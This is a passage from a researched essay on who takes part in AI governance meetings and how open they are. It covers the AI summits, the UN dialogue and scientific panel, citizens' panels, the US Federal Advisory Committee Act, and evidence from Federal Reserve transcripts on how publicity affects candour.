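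Host governments used the summits to promote themselves. A British minister said in a statement published by the UK Parliament that the Bletchley Park summit had established the country as a global leader on AI safety. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* accuses President Macron of turning the Paris meeting into a showcase for French technology firms. Just before it opened, he announced €109 billion of private investment in AI infrastructure. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported a "$200 billion boost" for India alongside the declaration.

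The political climate had changed too. *The Paris Summit*, from the Brussels think tank EPC, attributes the retreat from safety to the race between the United States and China. Donald Trump had returned to the presidency three weeks before the Paris summit, and his vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He would probably have said the same to a meeting of 150 people. Of these accounts, only RUSI's puts much stress on the broader programme, which it says had side events to suit "every stakeholder's taste", but even in that account the organisers themselves made the decisions about the safety report and the companies' promises.

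Nobody can isolate the effect of attendance, because there were only four summits and the host, the purpose and the politics changed along with the guest list. Seoul is easier to compare with Bletchley Park because Britain was still one of the hosts and the number of governments was about the same. Its agenda was broader, yet the companies' safety promises became more specific, so adding subjects need not weaken safety commitments. But Seoul did not admit many more people, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a host does.

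The best evidence about what newcomers want comes from the United Nations, which collected more than 1,500 written submissions from organisations and individuals before its own AI meeting in July 2026. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI. Most of the other groups ranked safety first, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that civil society sent the largest share of the submissions and that more than half of the suggestions came from Asia and Africa. The respondents chose to write in, and they may not have meant the same thing by safety. Still, the ranking suggests that inviting another 70 governments is more likely to draw a summit's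 focus away from safety than inviting another 70 campaign groups or universities.

The 2023 letter is evidence for the other side. Its signatories wanted less talk about existential risk and more about present harms, so inviting them all to the British summit would probably have left less time for discussing catastrophes. Whether that would have diluted the summit's focus on safety depends on the definition of safety. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* defines AI safety as preventing and reducing harms from AI, and its examples include economic harm to individuals. By that definition, a worker's fear of losing a job to AI is a safety concern, which the summit left out to concentrate on other dangers.

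### The UN dialogue and scientific panel

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Every member state could take part with equal standing, and companies, universities and civil society groups could register. Journalists had to apply for accreditation and send supporting documents. People acting solely in a personal capacity could not attend, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. They could send written submissions and, like anyone else, watch on the UN's web television service.

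CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants at the dialogue, with delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 other organisations. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports 2,200 people from over 100 countries. The Initiative, which works on human rights and technology, met with some of the participants immediately afterwards. They asked for more transparency about how the UN shaped the agenda and used the submissions it received. They spoke in small groups under the Chatham House Rule, so outsiders can't tell who made the request.

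A scientific panel also advises the Dialogue's hosts. The UN selected the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates after an open call, and they serve as individuals. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. A journalist therefore helps lead the UN's main body of AI experts, although she is there to take part in its work, not to report on it. A week before the Dialogue, the panel warned in a preliminary report that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing abilities.

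Outsiders can read that report and the United Nations' transcript of the co-chairs briefing member states. The panel, which meets mostly online, has to write its own rules of procedure, so it largely decides how much outsiders can learn about the discussions behind the report. CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that the panel needs to be open about its procedures for governments to accept it as legitimate.

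Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* raises a different problem, the panel members' financial interests. Three wealthy governments and a private fund with roots in technology fortunes pay for the panel's work. Among other scientific bodies, the European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration of interests in a searchable database, while the UN's climate panel has a standing committee review them in confidence. A list of panel members who have worked for AI companies might help an outsider judge a report on those companies more than a seat at an online meeting would.

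### Plans for 2027

The fifth summit in the governments' series will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, a month after the second UN Dialogue meets in New York. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), published by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and lists two priorities, prosperity and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Safety has therefore returned to the stated purpose, alongside economic growth. The hosts expect governments, international organisations, academics, companies and civil society groups. A series of earlier events, called Road to Geneva, will be open to most of the same groups. The published plans do not mention places for people outside these groups.

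The Swiss government has promised that sponsors' money will not influence the summit's agenda or political results, according to the Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). It has been somewhat less open about early advice. On 1 April 2026, two senior Swiss officials helped to moderate an invitation-only roundtable on the country's strategy for the summit. But the organisers also gathered comments from a wider community, and published the findings of both in GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026).

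### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

As the summits grew, a much smaller private series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, ran alongside them. It brings together senior scientists from China and the West, and some policy specialists, to discuss the most extreme risks. The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, an English country house, in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. Others followed in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025. Participants have included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The meetings are by invitation and closed to the general public.

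After each meeting the participants publish a short statement and the names of its signers. The statements are more specific about danger than anything the governments agreed in Paris or New Delhi. In Beijing the scientists proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without explicit human approval. In Venice they urged countries to prepare together for AI emergencies.

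The small guest list probably made that easier, as did the choice of guests, nearly all of whom already took catastrophic risk seriously. The scientists also had no voters or investors to please, and no power to carry out what they proposed, whereas the 16 companies that made promises to governments in Seoul could act on them. The dialogues' statements name individuals, unlike the summaries from Bletchley Park, which did not name speakers. A reader can therefore see which scientists supported the red lines, but not which other red lines they considered or who argued against them.

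## Panels of ordinary citizens alongside the experts

The plans for the 2027 Geneva summit mention no places for ordinary members of the public. If the hosts let anyone attend, they would get the people who chose to come, and Fung noted that such people tend to be wealthier and better educated or to have strong views. The organisers of a citizens' panel instead recruit its members. According to DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?*, there have been more than 1,000 such panels worldwide. People often call the larger ones citizens' assemblies.

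### How a panel works

In November 2025 the AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, and the University of Geneva ran a panel on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the panel in enough detail to show the usual steps.

1. **Random invitation.** The organisers wrote to 7,000 addresses that the Swiss statistical office had picked at random. Of these people, 734 filled in a questionnaire about AI, and 177 of them were willing and free to attend for four days.
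2. **Balancing.** The organisers drew 40 members by lot from the 177, but adjusted each volunteer's chances so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and political position. They also tried to cover every French-speaking canton.
3. **Payment.** Organisers of such panels usually pay members for their time and travel, because otherwise people who would lose wages tend to stay at home.
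4. **Briefing.** A professor explained how AI works, how it developed, and how much data, computing power and energy it needs.
5. **Questioning of experts.** The members put questions to specialists and talked with two members of the national parliament.
6. **Private deliberation.** The members worked in small groups and agreed to keep those discussions confidential. They identified eight clusters of issues and cut them to five.
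7. **A written report.** On the last day they edited their proposals together on a large screen and voted where they had to choose. The organisers published the French wording unchanged.
8. **A reply from those in power.** Ideally, whoever will make the decision promises beforehand to answer each recommendation. The Swiss organisers hoped to feed the proposals into later debates, but their report mentions no such promise.

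The sixth step gives citizens the same chance to speak candidly in private that scientists have asked for at many of their own meetings.

### The arithmetic of a small panel

If a group makes up 10% of the population and the organisers choose 12 people purely at random, each person chosen has a 0.9 probability of being from outside the group. The probability that the panel includes no one from the group is therefore 0.9^12, or about 28%. For a panel of 100, it is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%.

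A real population contains many groups of that size, so a small panel is more likely to leave out at least one of them. The last column of this table assumes five groups that don't overlap, each with 10% of the population.

| Members chosen at random | Chance of missing one particular group | Chance of missing at least one of five groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 28% | 85% |
| 23 | 9% | 39% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 7% |
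| 100 | 0.003% | 0.013% |

This is why organisers balance small panels deliberately. They can make sure that a panel of 12 includes at least one member of a particular group, but one person cannot show how much that group's members disagree with each other. Organisers also cannot balance every characteristic at once. Four age bands, two sexes, three levels of education and three shades of opinion make 72 combinations, far more than 12 seats can cover. A panel might have the right numbers of young people and sceptics but no young sceptics.

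The figures in the table also assume that everyone who is invited agrees to come, but hardly anyone does. The 177 Swiss volunteers were 2.5% of the people invited. The Australian researcher Stacy Carter reports the same rate for a health jury, whose organisers sent 6,300 letters and got 157 responses for 30 places. If our 10% group volunteers half as often as everyone else, it makes up about 5% of the volunteers. A panel of 12 drawn at random from those volunteers would include none of the group 52% of the time.

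The Swiss organisers measured part of this bias. Graduates made up 44% of the people who answered the questionnaire and 49% of those who volunteered, while people on the political right made up 11% of respondents and 7% of volunteers. The weighted draw overcorrected for education, leaving graduates with 37.5% of the seats. It raised the right's share to 8%, which was three of the 37 members who gave a political position, one fewer than needed to match the questionnaire.

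The questionnaire was an imperfect basis for comparison because only about a tenth of the people invited had answered it. The organisers suspected that the technical subject had put off some people who knew little about AI. Weighting the volunteers by age or education cannot correct for the absence of people who threw the letter away because they distrust universities.

### Denmark puts lay people in the experts' seats

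The Danish parliament set up a Board of Technology in 1986 to encourage public debate about technology and provide independent advice (Heierbacher, *The Danish Board of Technology*). The board borrowed the consensus conference from the United States, where experts had used it since 1977 to assess medical technologies. The Danes adapted it for ordinary citizens (Hendriks 2005, *Lay Citizen Deliberations*).

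A Danish panel had 12 to 16 members, who spent two weekends preparing and then questioned experts, interest groups and policymakers at a conference open to the public. The members helped decide what to ask and whom to ask. Only the panel wrote the conclusions, which were supposed to be a real consensus rather than the result of a vote or negotiation, according to *The Danish Consensus Conference*. The experts acted as advisers, unlike at Asilomar in 1975, where the scientists made the decisions and three lawyers advised them for an hour.

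To make the conferences useful, the board started work several months before parliament had to deal with an issue, according to the encyclopedia article *Consensus Conferences*. In 1987 a panel considered gene technology in industry and agriculture, and parliament then decided not to fund work on the genetic engineering of animals in a research programme. This is fairly good evidence that the panel influenced parliament, although the politicians may have had other reasons too. According to Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation, it is unclear what effect a later conference about putting an economic value on the environment had.

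Other countries copied the model. Britain's first consensus conference, on plant biotechnology in 1994, had a panel of 16 that included a road sweeper, an airline pilot and a retired engineer (Open University, *Consensus conferences*). In 2007 the sociologist Anders Blok, who studied one conference in detail in *Experts on public trial*, noted growing international interest in the Danish experience. In 2011 the Danish government dissolved the board. A private foundation took over its work and still holds consensus conferences.

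### The Australian jury on genome editing, 2021

In June 2021, 23 Australians met for four days at Old Parliament House in Canberra to discuss when human genome editing might be acceptable. The organisers had first interviewed people to find out the range of opinions. They then screened 123 candidates and picked jurors who reflected both that range and the country's demographics, according to Nicol and colleagues in *Genome editing formulating an Australian community response*. The organisers also recruited a control group of 21 similar people, who answered questions but did not attend.

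The Australian Department of Health's *Is human gene editing good for our health?* lists the government grant as A$460,000. That is A$20,000 per juror, but the project also included interviews with experts, several workshops and a survey of 1,008 other Australians.

Most jurors supported editing that patients would not pass on to their children, if it relieved suffering, was properly regulated and reached the people who needed it most. They wanted no heritable editing until there had been more research on its safety and more discussion with the public. The jury's interim report, reproduced in the blog post *Genome Editing* (2021), lists twelve recommendations. One would require "meaningful participation by members of the public" in any process for approving heritable editing.

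Nicol and colleagues admit that the jurors' views largely mirror what scientific and policy bodies had already written. It is fair to ask why the government paid for the jury, but nobody could have known beforehand that the views would match, and they differed slightly on one point. The committee of the 2018 Hong Kong summit had said it was time to define a path towards clinical trials of heritable editing, while the jurors wanted more public engagement before anyone went that far.

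Two jurors presented the findings to an audience of medical science policymakers. One, Stephen Merrett, found it "scary to look at the audience" but was encouraged that they had come. The University of Canberra, where several of the organisers worked, reports that the national gene technology regulator and the health research council received the jury's report well. The organisers' article *Points to consider in the development of national human genome editing policy* presents five policy themes that draw on the project. None of this shows that the jury changed a decision, and the organisers wrote that its conclusions "should not be seen as decisive".

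### The People's Panel on AI, 2023

Connected by Data brought together 11 members of the public during the week of the Bletchley Park summit. They could not enter the summit, so they went to the AI Fringe, a programme of public talks and discussions in London. They heard speakers, deliberated with the help of facilitators and presented their recommendations on the Friday. They wanted a global body to govern AI, a British system that put citizens at the centre of decisions, and training for people whose work AI would change.

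Governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration two days earlier, so the panel could not have influenced it. The panel's members raised the subject that trade unions had accused the summit of neglecting, although they did not represent any union. This is useful evidence that the concern went beyond organised campaigners, but the panel was small and its host, Connected by Data, was not neutral, having announced the open letter criticising the summit that week.

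The panel continued after the summit, and its members worked with Public Voices in AI, a research project that also surveyed more than 3,500 people in Britain, according to UKAIRS, a British AI research symposium. This gave them some influence on research about public attitudes, which is easier to get than influence on a government.

### What the Swiss panel wanted

The 40 Swiss members had more time than the People's Panel and produced 20 proposals, by the organisers' count. They wanted a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit how people and companies use it, and a levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. Some of their ideas would be unlikely to come out of a meeting of AI specialists, such as a label to certify that a human had made something, and more money for sports clubs, scouts, theatre and dance so that people would keep meeting in person.

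The panel said less about the danger that dominated the Bletchley summit, that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. In the questionnaire, 63% of respondents had been very or extremely concerned about this. In its introduction, the panel calls for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master", but none of its proposals deals specifically with the most capable models. So a panel of ordinary people would probably broaden the agenda of a meeting on frontier AI, and might move it away from the risks the experts most wanted to discuss.

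### Learning or persuasion?

Panel members often change their minds, sometimes by a lot. In *Involving a Citizens’ Jury in Decisions on Individual Screening for Prostate Cancer*, 71% of the jurors thought beforehand that a common blood test for the disease was useful, but only 31% thought so afterwards. All ten men on the jury had been willing to take the test, and by the end only one still was. The change is too large to dismiss, even though only 15 jurors answered before and 13 after.

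On AI and gene editing, by contrast, most of the measured changes have been towards acceptance. The Swiss members viewed AI more favourably at the end, by a statistically significant margin. The Australian jurors became more interested and accepting, though they still disagreed. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes an experiment on whether governments should use AI to help place refugees, run a welfare-to-work programme and decide on parole. Participants became more supportive as they learned about these uses, and the experiment had a control group, which makes it easier to attribute the change to the event.

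That experiment was a deliberative poll, in which people answer the same questions before and after they discuss a subject but do not write joint recommendations. Deliberative polls can therefore be much larger than juries. For an American poll in October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, whose AI law they discussed, along with 340 people in control groups. In an earlier poll on chatbots, held for Meta, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found that some opinions changed substantially, and participants in every country rated the event at least 8 out of 10.

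More information does not always lead people to agree. For *A citizens' jury on euthanasia/assisted dying* (2019), Walker, Egan and colleagues gave 15 New Zealanders two and a half days to decide whether the law should change. After hearing arguments for and against, the jurors failed to agree and became more polarised, with several moving to strong support or strong opposition. Whether a blood test saves lives is mainly a question of fact, but assisted dying is also a question of values, which evidence cannot settle. Safety questions about a new technology usually involve both facts and values.

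These studies contradict the fear among some of Berg's colleagues that lay people would want to ban what they did not understand. But they do not prove that the panel members reached better conclusions. Jurors may change their opinions because they have learned the facts or because they have heard a one-sided set of witnesses, and researchers cannot tell which from a questionnaire.

### Who frames the question?

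Organisers choose the question, the briefing and most of the witnesses, so they can influence the answer without meaning to. Some of the Australian jurors told the organisers that they needed more time and more critical views of genome editing. In their analysis, the organisers wrote that the jury had not fully discussed the role of private companies or the use of embryos. The organisers had to return to embryo research in later interviews and an online forum.

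The Swiss panel shows how hard the problem is to avoid. The EPFL AI Center hosted and helped pay for the panel, and one of its professors gave the opening talk and spoke again the next day. One of the proposals is for lasting funding for AI research, with EPFL named as an example of where the money should go.

The members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but they could not easily have noticed if an argument had been left out. A better defence is that, before the panel met, 57% of the people who answered the questionnaire already trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. The members might well have favoured university research whoever had briefed them. Still, a university that wants to know whether the public would fund it should probably ask somebody else to run the panel.

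The Danish practice of letting panel members help choose the questions and the experts reduces the organisers' control. Asking known opponents of a technology to approve the briefing material would also reduce it. Neither measure removes that control entirely, because someone still has to decide what the panel is about. Expert meetings have the same weakness. At Asilomar, Berg and his fellow organisers chose both the scientists and the subject, and they set the broader ethical questions aside.

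### Little influence, or decoration

Many panels report to nobody in particular. After a British jury discussed the editing of human embryos in 2022, its organisers said they were preparing a briefing for policymakers. According to *What's the use of the UK Citizens jury on human embryo editing?* (2024), the briefing was still unavailable two years later, and it was not known whether anyone had sent policymakers the results. The jury's evaluators, Curato, Parry and van Dijk (2023), were more sympathetic, but in *Evaluation Report UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* they call such panels "a relatively marginal practice" and want more evidence that the panels affect policy. Curato herself had helped to run the Australian jury.

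A panel without influence can be worse than no panel if organisers use it for show. They can hold one alongside an expert meeting, photograph the members with a minister and claim that the public has been consulted. The members will have given up several weekends without influencing any decision, and critics will find it harder to complain that nobody asked the public.

Citizen panels have had influence when a public body needed their answer. The Cambridge city council appointed its review board because it had to decide whether to allow the research, and it adopted the board's recommendations. The Danish board worked to parliament's timetable. The jury in Canberra and the panel in Lausanne were at least as carefully designed, but no council or parliament had to vote on their conclusions.

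Connected by Data now wants to build a link between citizens' panels and AI governance. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies calls for "docking points" at the UN dialogue and the 2027 summit, which are fixed points in the process where officials would hear and consider the conclusions of panels around the world. This would make a panel harder to ignore, though officials could still hear its conclusions and do nothing. A promise to publish written reasons for each rejected recommendation would put more pressure on them. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee has itself recommended a citizens' assembly on AI, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*.

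The political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, make a more ambitious proposal in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). They argue that AI companies and governments might all prefer to slow down if each could trust the others to do the same. That would take inspectors to check what the companies are doing and a witness whom all sides believe, so they propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of both the companies and national governments.

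An assembly like that would have no authority over the US or Chinese governments, and it is hard to know whether either would trust it. It would also face the sampling problem on a much larger scale. A country of 40 million people has about 0.5% of the world's population, so a random global panel of 100 would have about a 61% chance of including nobody from that country.

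## Open-meeting laws and the evidence on candour

Most of the organisers described so far could decide whether to let outsiders watch. Committees that advise the US government usually can't, because the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires them to meet in public. About 1,000 of these committees exist in a given year, according to *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a guide from ACUS, the federal body that studies government procedure. The FDA's advisory committees are among them.

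Defenders of closed meetings usually argue that experts speak more frankly in private. This is hard to check because there is seldom a record of what people say when they believe no outsider will ever hear it. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, kept such a record for years without telling the people it recorded.

### What the 1972 Act requires

The Act mainly gives outsiders a right to watch. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023), an agency must announce a committee meeting at least 15 days ahead, with a summary of the agenda, and hold it somewhere the public can reasonably reach. The committee must keep detailed minutes that list who attended. Anyone may submit a written statement, but people may speak only if the agency's guidelines allow it. The agency that oversees advisory committees says the Act "is not a public participation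 statute". The Act requires a fair balance of viewpoints among committee members but reserves no seats for lay people.

An agency can close all or part of a meeting under ten exemptions taken from another open-government law, the Government in the Sunshine Act. They cover matters such as trade secrets and national security, but none covers a simple wish to speak frankly.

Committee members may also meet privately before the public meeting to gather information, analyse the issues or draft position papers for the full committee to discuss. Critics worry that agencies could use this exception to conduct substantive business by email. In 2011 ACUS suggested letting committees deliberate in a moderated online forum that would stay open for longer than a meeting, so that outsiders could read those exchanges too. By October 2023 the government had not adopted the idea.

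The *Federal Advisory Committee Act* exempts committees that advise the Central Intelligence Agency, the Federal Reserve, or state or local officials. The Cambridge citizens' board of 1976 advised local officials, so the Act did not require it to meet in public.

### Why a private meeting escapes

The Act applies only to groups that a statute, the president or an agency has "established or utilized" to get advice for the president or the government, as the US District Court for the District of Columbia explained in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). According to Marchsteiner's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, the group must also have at least one member from outside the permanent federal workforce, such as a business leader or a member of the public.

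The government did not set up the Future of Life Institute's 2017 conference or the 2025 meeting at Asilomar, so the Act did not apply to either. It makes little difference whether officials later use the results. The Justice Department regularly consulted a committee of the American Bar Association, a private body for lawyers, about possible judges. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that the department had not "utilized" the committee in the Act's sense, although it had in the everyday sense of the word.

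As a result, the public would have a right to watch 100 specialists write safety rules in a hotel if a federal agency had convened them, but not if a charity had.

### The president's science advisers, 1992

The first President Bush's administration formed the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology (PCAST) in early 1990. The council did much of its work in private, which prompted a lawsuit. Reppert reported in *Lawsuit Spurs Debate Over PCAST Meetings* that members defended the closed sessions, saying they allowed more candid and objective advice on sensitive matters such as AIDS research and biodiversity, and more give-and-take between opposing views.

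A federal judge ordered the council to open part of its June 1992 meeting, and the public part was longer than before. The agenda included federally funded AIDS research and the superconducting supercollider, a large, expensive particle accelerator. These subjects were politically awkward in an election year but not secret. The members' only argument for meeting in private was that it allowed candour, and the Act has no exemption for that.

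### The National Academy of Sciences, 1997

The National Academy of Sciences is a private organisation, but Congress chartered it to advise the government, and agencies pay for many of its studies. In the 1990s one of its committees revised a guide to laboratory animal care that the federal health department relied on. Animal-welfare campaigners sued for access to the committee's meetings, and in January 1997 a federal appeals court ruled in their favour in *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Shalala*. The judges held that the department had "utilized" the committee, partly because the Supreme Court, in its 1989 opinion, had named the Academy as the kind of semi-public body the word was meant to cover.

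The Academy feared for its independence because the Act requires a federal official to attend every meeting and allows that official to adjourn it. This would give an agency power over the scientists reviewing its work. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and in December 1997 Congress exempted the Academy's committees.

The exemption came with conditions. An agency may not use an Academy committee's advice unless the Academy has published the members' names and short biographies and let the public comment on them. The committee must normally open its sessions to the public when it gathers information from outsiders. It can deliberate in private, but the Academy must then publish a brief summary that lists the topics discussed and the people present.

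### The AI commission, 2019 to 2021

In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a 15-member body chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. It received more than 100 briefings and held several meetings, but published no notices, agendas or minutes. In September 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, asked for access to the meetings and records. The commission acknowledged the request but did nothing else, so EPIC sued two weeks later.

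In December 2019 Judge McFadden ruled that the commission was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request existing documents. The government then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee, so the commission had no duty to open its meetings. In June 2020 McFadden ruled that the commission was both. He pointed out that Congress had exempted other bodies from the open-meeting rules in the same law and could have exempted this one. He also rejected the argument that the members were permanent part-time federal employees, since their jobs would end with the commission. He ordered the commission to announce its meetings, open them to the public and publish its records.

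The commission held its first public meeting on 20 July 2020. By then it had also handed over thousands of pages of records, according to EPIC's *AI Commission Holds First Public Meeting* (2020). The two sides settled the rest of the case a year later, as Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021) reports.

EPIC won nearly everything it wanted, but only after the commission had existed for almost two years and its final report was due in eight months. At the first live-streamed meeting, the members approved their recommendations unanimously, according to Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020). Viewers would have had no way to tell whether the members simply agreed or had settled their disagreements while preparing for the meeting.

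### The transcripts nobody was supposed to read

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, meets in private eight times a year. It has 19 members when full, 12 of whom vote at any one time. From the 1970s its staff taped the discussions to help them write the minutes. The members thought the staff then erased the tapes. The staff did record over them, but only after typing out nearly everything, and they kept the typescripts.

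Most members of the Federal Reserve's policy committee learned in October 1993 that transcripts of their meetings had been kept. A congressman was then pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, told Congress that if members expected publication, the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Federal Reserve nevertheless agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members soon assumed that new ones would be published in the same way.

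This gave researchers an unusually good natural experiment, because they could compare what the same people said before and after learning that outsiders would read it. The members had not chosen or expected the change, so they could not have adjusted their behaviour in advance, except for a few who had heard about the typescripts earlier that year.

The transcripts also show how much disagreement the public votes concealed. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, read the discussions from 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether each member agreed with Greenspan's proposed interest rate. In her corrected figures, voting members disagreed aloud 11.8% of the time (about 86 times) but voted against him only 7.5% of the time (about 55 times). The original article had put spoken disagreement at 28%, so older accounts that rely on it greatly exaggerate the gap.

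Members without a vote disagreed more often, at a rate of 19.3%. These members were all heads of regional reserve banks, while the governors in Washington, who worked alongside Greenspan, always had votes. The higher rate therefore does not by itself show that people are franker when they have no formal power.

### Less disagreement after 1993

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, were the first to use the discovery as an experiment. They examined the discussions from 1989 to 1997 to test whether members became less willing to challenge Greenspan's proposal once they knew about the transcripts. They allowed for the state of the economy and the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts, because members might also agree more when the right policy is more obvious.

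Members did become less likely to disagree aloud. The researchers also checked the votes, which the Federal Reserve had published all along. If publicity caused the change, it should have affected the discussion but not the votes, and that is what they found. Members also became less likely to object in the discussion and then vote in favour.

Meade and Stasavage argue that greater openness may have let Greenspan's views dominate. Their summary of the study gives the direction of the change but not its size, so it is hard to say how much candour the committee lost. Meade's correction covers only her 2005 article and does not show whether the error affected the later study of the same meetings.

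### Better preparation and more conformity

*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) tests for both a benefit and a cost of transparency. Economic theory predicts two opposite effects on people who care about their reputations and know that outsiders will judge them. They should prepare better (discipline), but they may also avoid standing out from the group (conformity).

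Each meeting had two main parts, and the researchers expected the effects to differ between them. Members first described the state of the economy, usually from material they had gathered over several weeks. Greenspan then proposed a policy and the others responded, with less chance to prepare. The researchers used software to count words, questions and numbers and to sort the language into 40 topics. They concentrated on the 19 people who were members when the news came out, and covered the four years before it and the four years after.

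They compared newcomers with veterans to separate the effect of concern about reputation from that of everything else that changed in the 1990s. Newcomers have more of a reputation still to build, so publicity should affect them more. The table gives the results for the policy discussion, as percentages of the average before November 1993. The last column shows how much more a newcomer's behaviour changed than that of a colleague with 20 more years at the Federal Reserve.

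| In the policy discussion | Average change for all members | Extra change for newcomers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words spoken | +30% | No clear difference |
| Separate statements | −16% | −34% |
| Questions asked | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers quoted | +45% | +78% |

Members spoke for longer, interrupted less and asked fewer questions. In the earlier discussion of the economy, they quoted 53% more numbers. Newcomers brought up a wider range of topics than before in that discussion, but a narrower range in the policy discussion.

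The averages may exaggerate the fall in statements and questions, because after 1993 the Federal Reserve's staff lightly edited the transcripts to make them easier to read and may have removed some short interjections. The comparison between newcomers and veterans is more reliable on this point, because the editing should have affected both groups.

The evidence of conformity is weaker than people who cite these studies might expect. Hansen and colleagues used the topics each member discussed to estimate the probability that the member was going along with Greenspan. That probability did not change significantly for the committee as a whole, but it rose by about three percentage points more for newcomers than for veterans. When they tried the same comparison with Meade and Stasavage's own measure of disagreement, the difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

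The evidence of better preparation also has a weak point. As a check, the researchers reran the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, when nothing relevant had changed. Nearly all the effects disappeared, as they should have. But the estimated extra rise in how many numbers newcomers quoted in the economic discussion was almost as large for the false date (47.5%) as for the real one (48.1%). Only the real-date estimate was statistically significant, and the researchers attributed the other to noise, but the similarity still casts some doubt on the finding.

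The researchers then tried to find out which effect mattered more by checking whether the topics a member raised later appeared in colleagues' remarks. By this measure, newcomers became more influential after 1993. Their influence on Greenspan at the following meeting grew 2% to 12% more than a veteran's, depending on how similarity was measured. The researchers concluded that the gain from preparation was at least as important as the loss from conformity. This is reasonable, but colleagues can take up a topic even if it isn't a good one, and the researchers do not claim that interest-rate decisions improved.

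Another possibility is that the real arguments moved out of the recorded meeting. One former governor recalled that Greenspan used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain his views. The researchers repeated their analysis without the governors, leaving mainly the regional bank heads, who worked in other cities and had fewer chances to talk privately. The effects became stronger, with an extra fall of 81% in newcomers' questions. Private talks in Washington therefore probably do not explain the results, although the bank heads could still have talked by telephone.

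### A newer study of whether the advice improved

A committee can disagree less and still give better advice. In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) tried to estimate how often members recommended the right policy. They fitted a statistical model of each member's information, preferences and concern for their reputation to the committee's discussions from 1970 to 2008.

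They also found less dissent on average after 1993, but the estimated chance of a correct recommendation was higher when members expected publication. Openness helped in recessions and did harm in booms, but the gain was larger overall. The model gives mistakes in booms and recessions equal weight, so someone who feared inflation above all might judge the overall effect differently.

Iaryczower and colleagues explain the gain differently from Hansen and his colleagues. They doubt that preparation was the main issue, because members already had large staffs to prepare for them. In their account, members who leaned towards high or low interest rates whatever the evidence hid that bias to look competent. If so, losing some of the disagreement would have done little harm.

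This result is the most relevant to the case for closed meetings, but it also depends the most on assumptions, because nobody observed the correct interest rate in 1985 and it has to be inferred from a model.

### What carries over to a safety meeting

Opening expert meetings on new technology to the public would probably make discussion less spontaneous too. A young virologist who expects her words to be published may well ask fewer questions, particularly ones that would reveal what she doesn't know. Lawrence Roos, a former regional bank head, said that a young colleague with a career to make and a family to feed tended to oppose the governors more mildly. Many junior scientists also have careers to make and families to feed.

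But closing a meeting would not protect junior participants from the senior people in the room. At the Federal Reserve, Greenspan heard every objection before and after 1993. At a scientific meeting, the person a young researcher least wants to offend may be at the same table, and may review her next grant application.

Publicity may improve preparation less at a one-off meeting than at the Federal Reserve. Federal Reserve members met every few weeks, received detailed briefings and could raise a point at one meeting to influence the next. People at a three-day conference have one chance to prepare and no later meeting to influence. But they are also less likely to have a large staff to prepare for them, so the prospect of publicity might make more difference to how much work they do.

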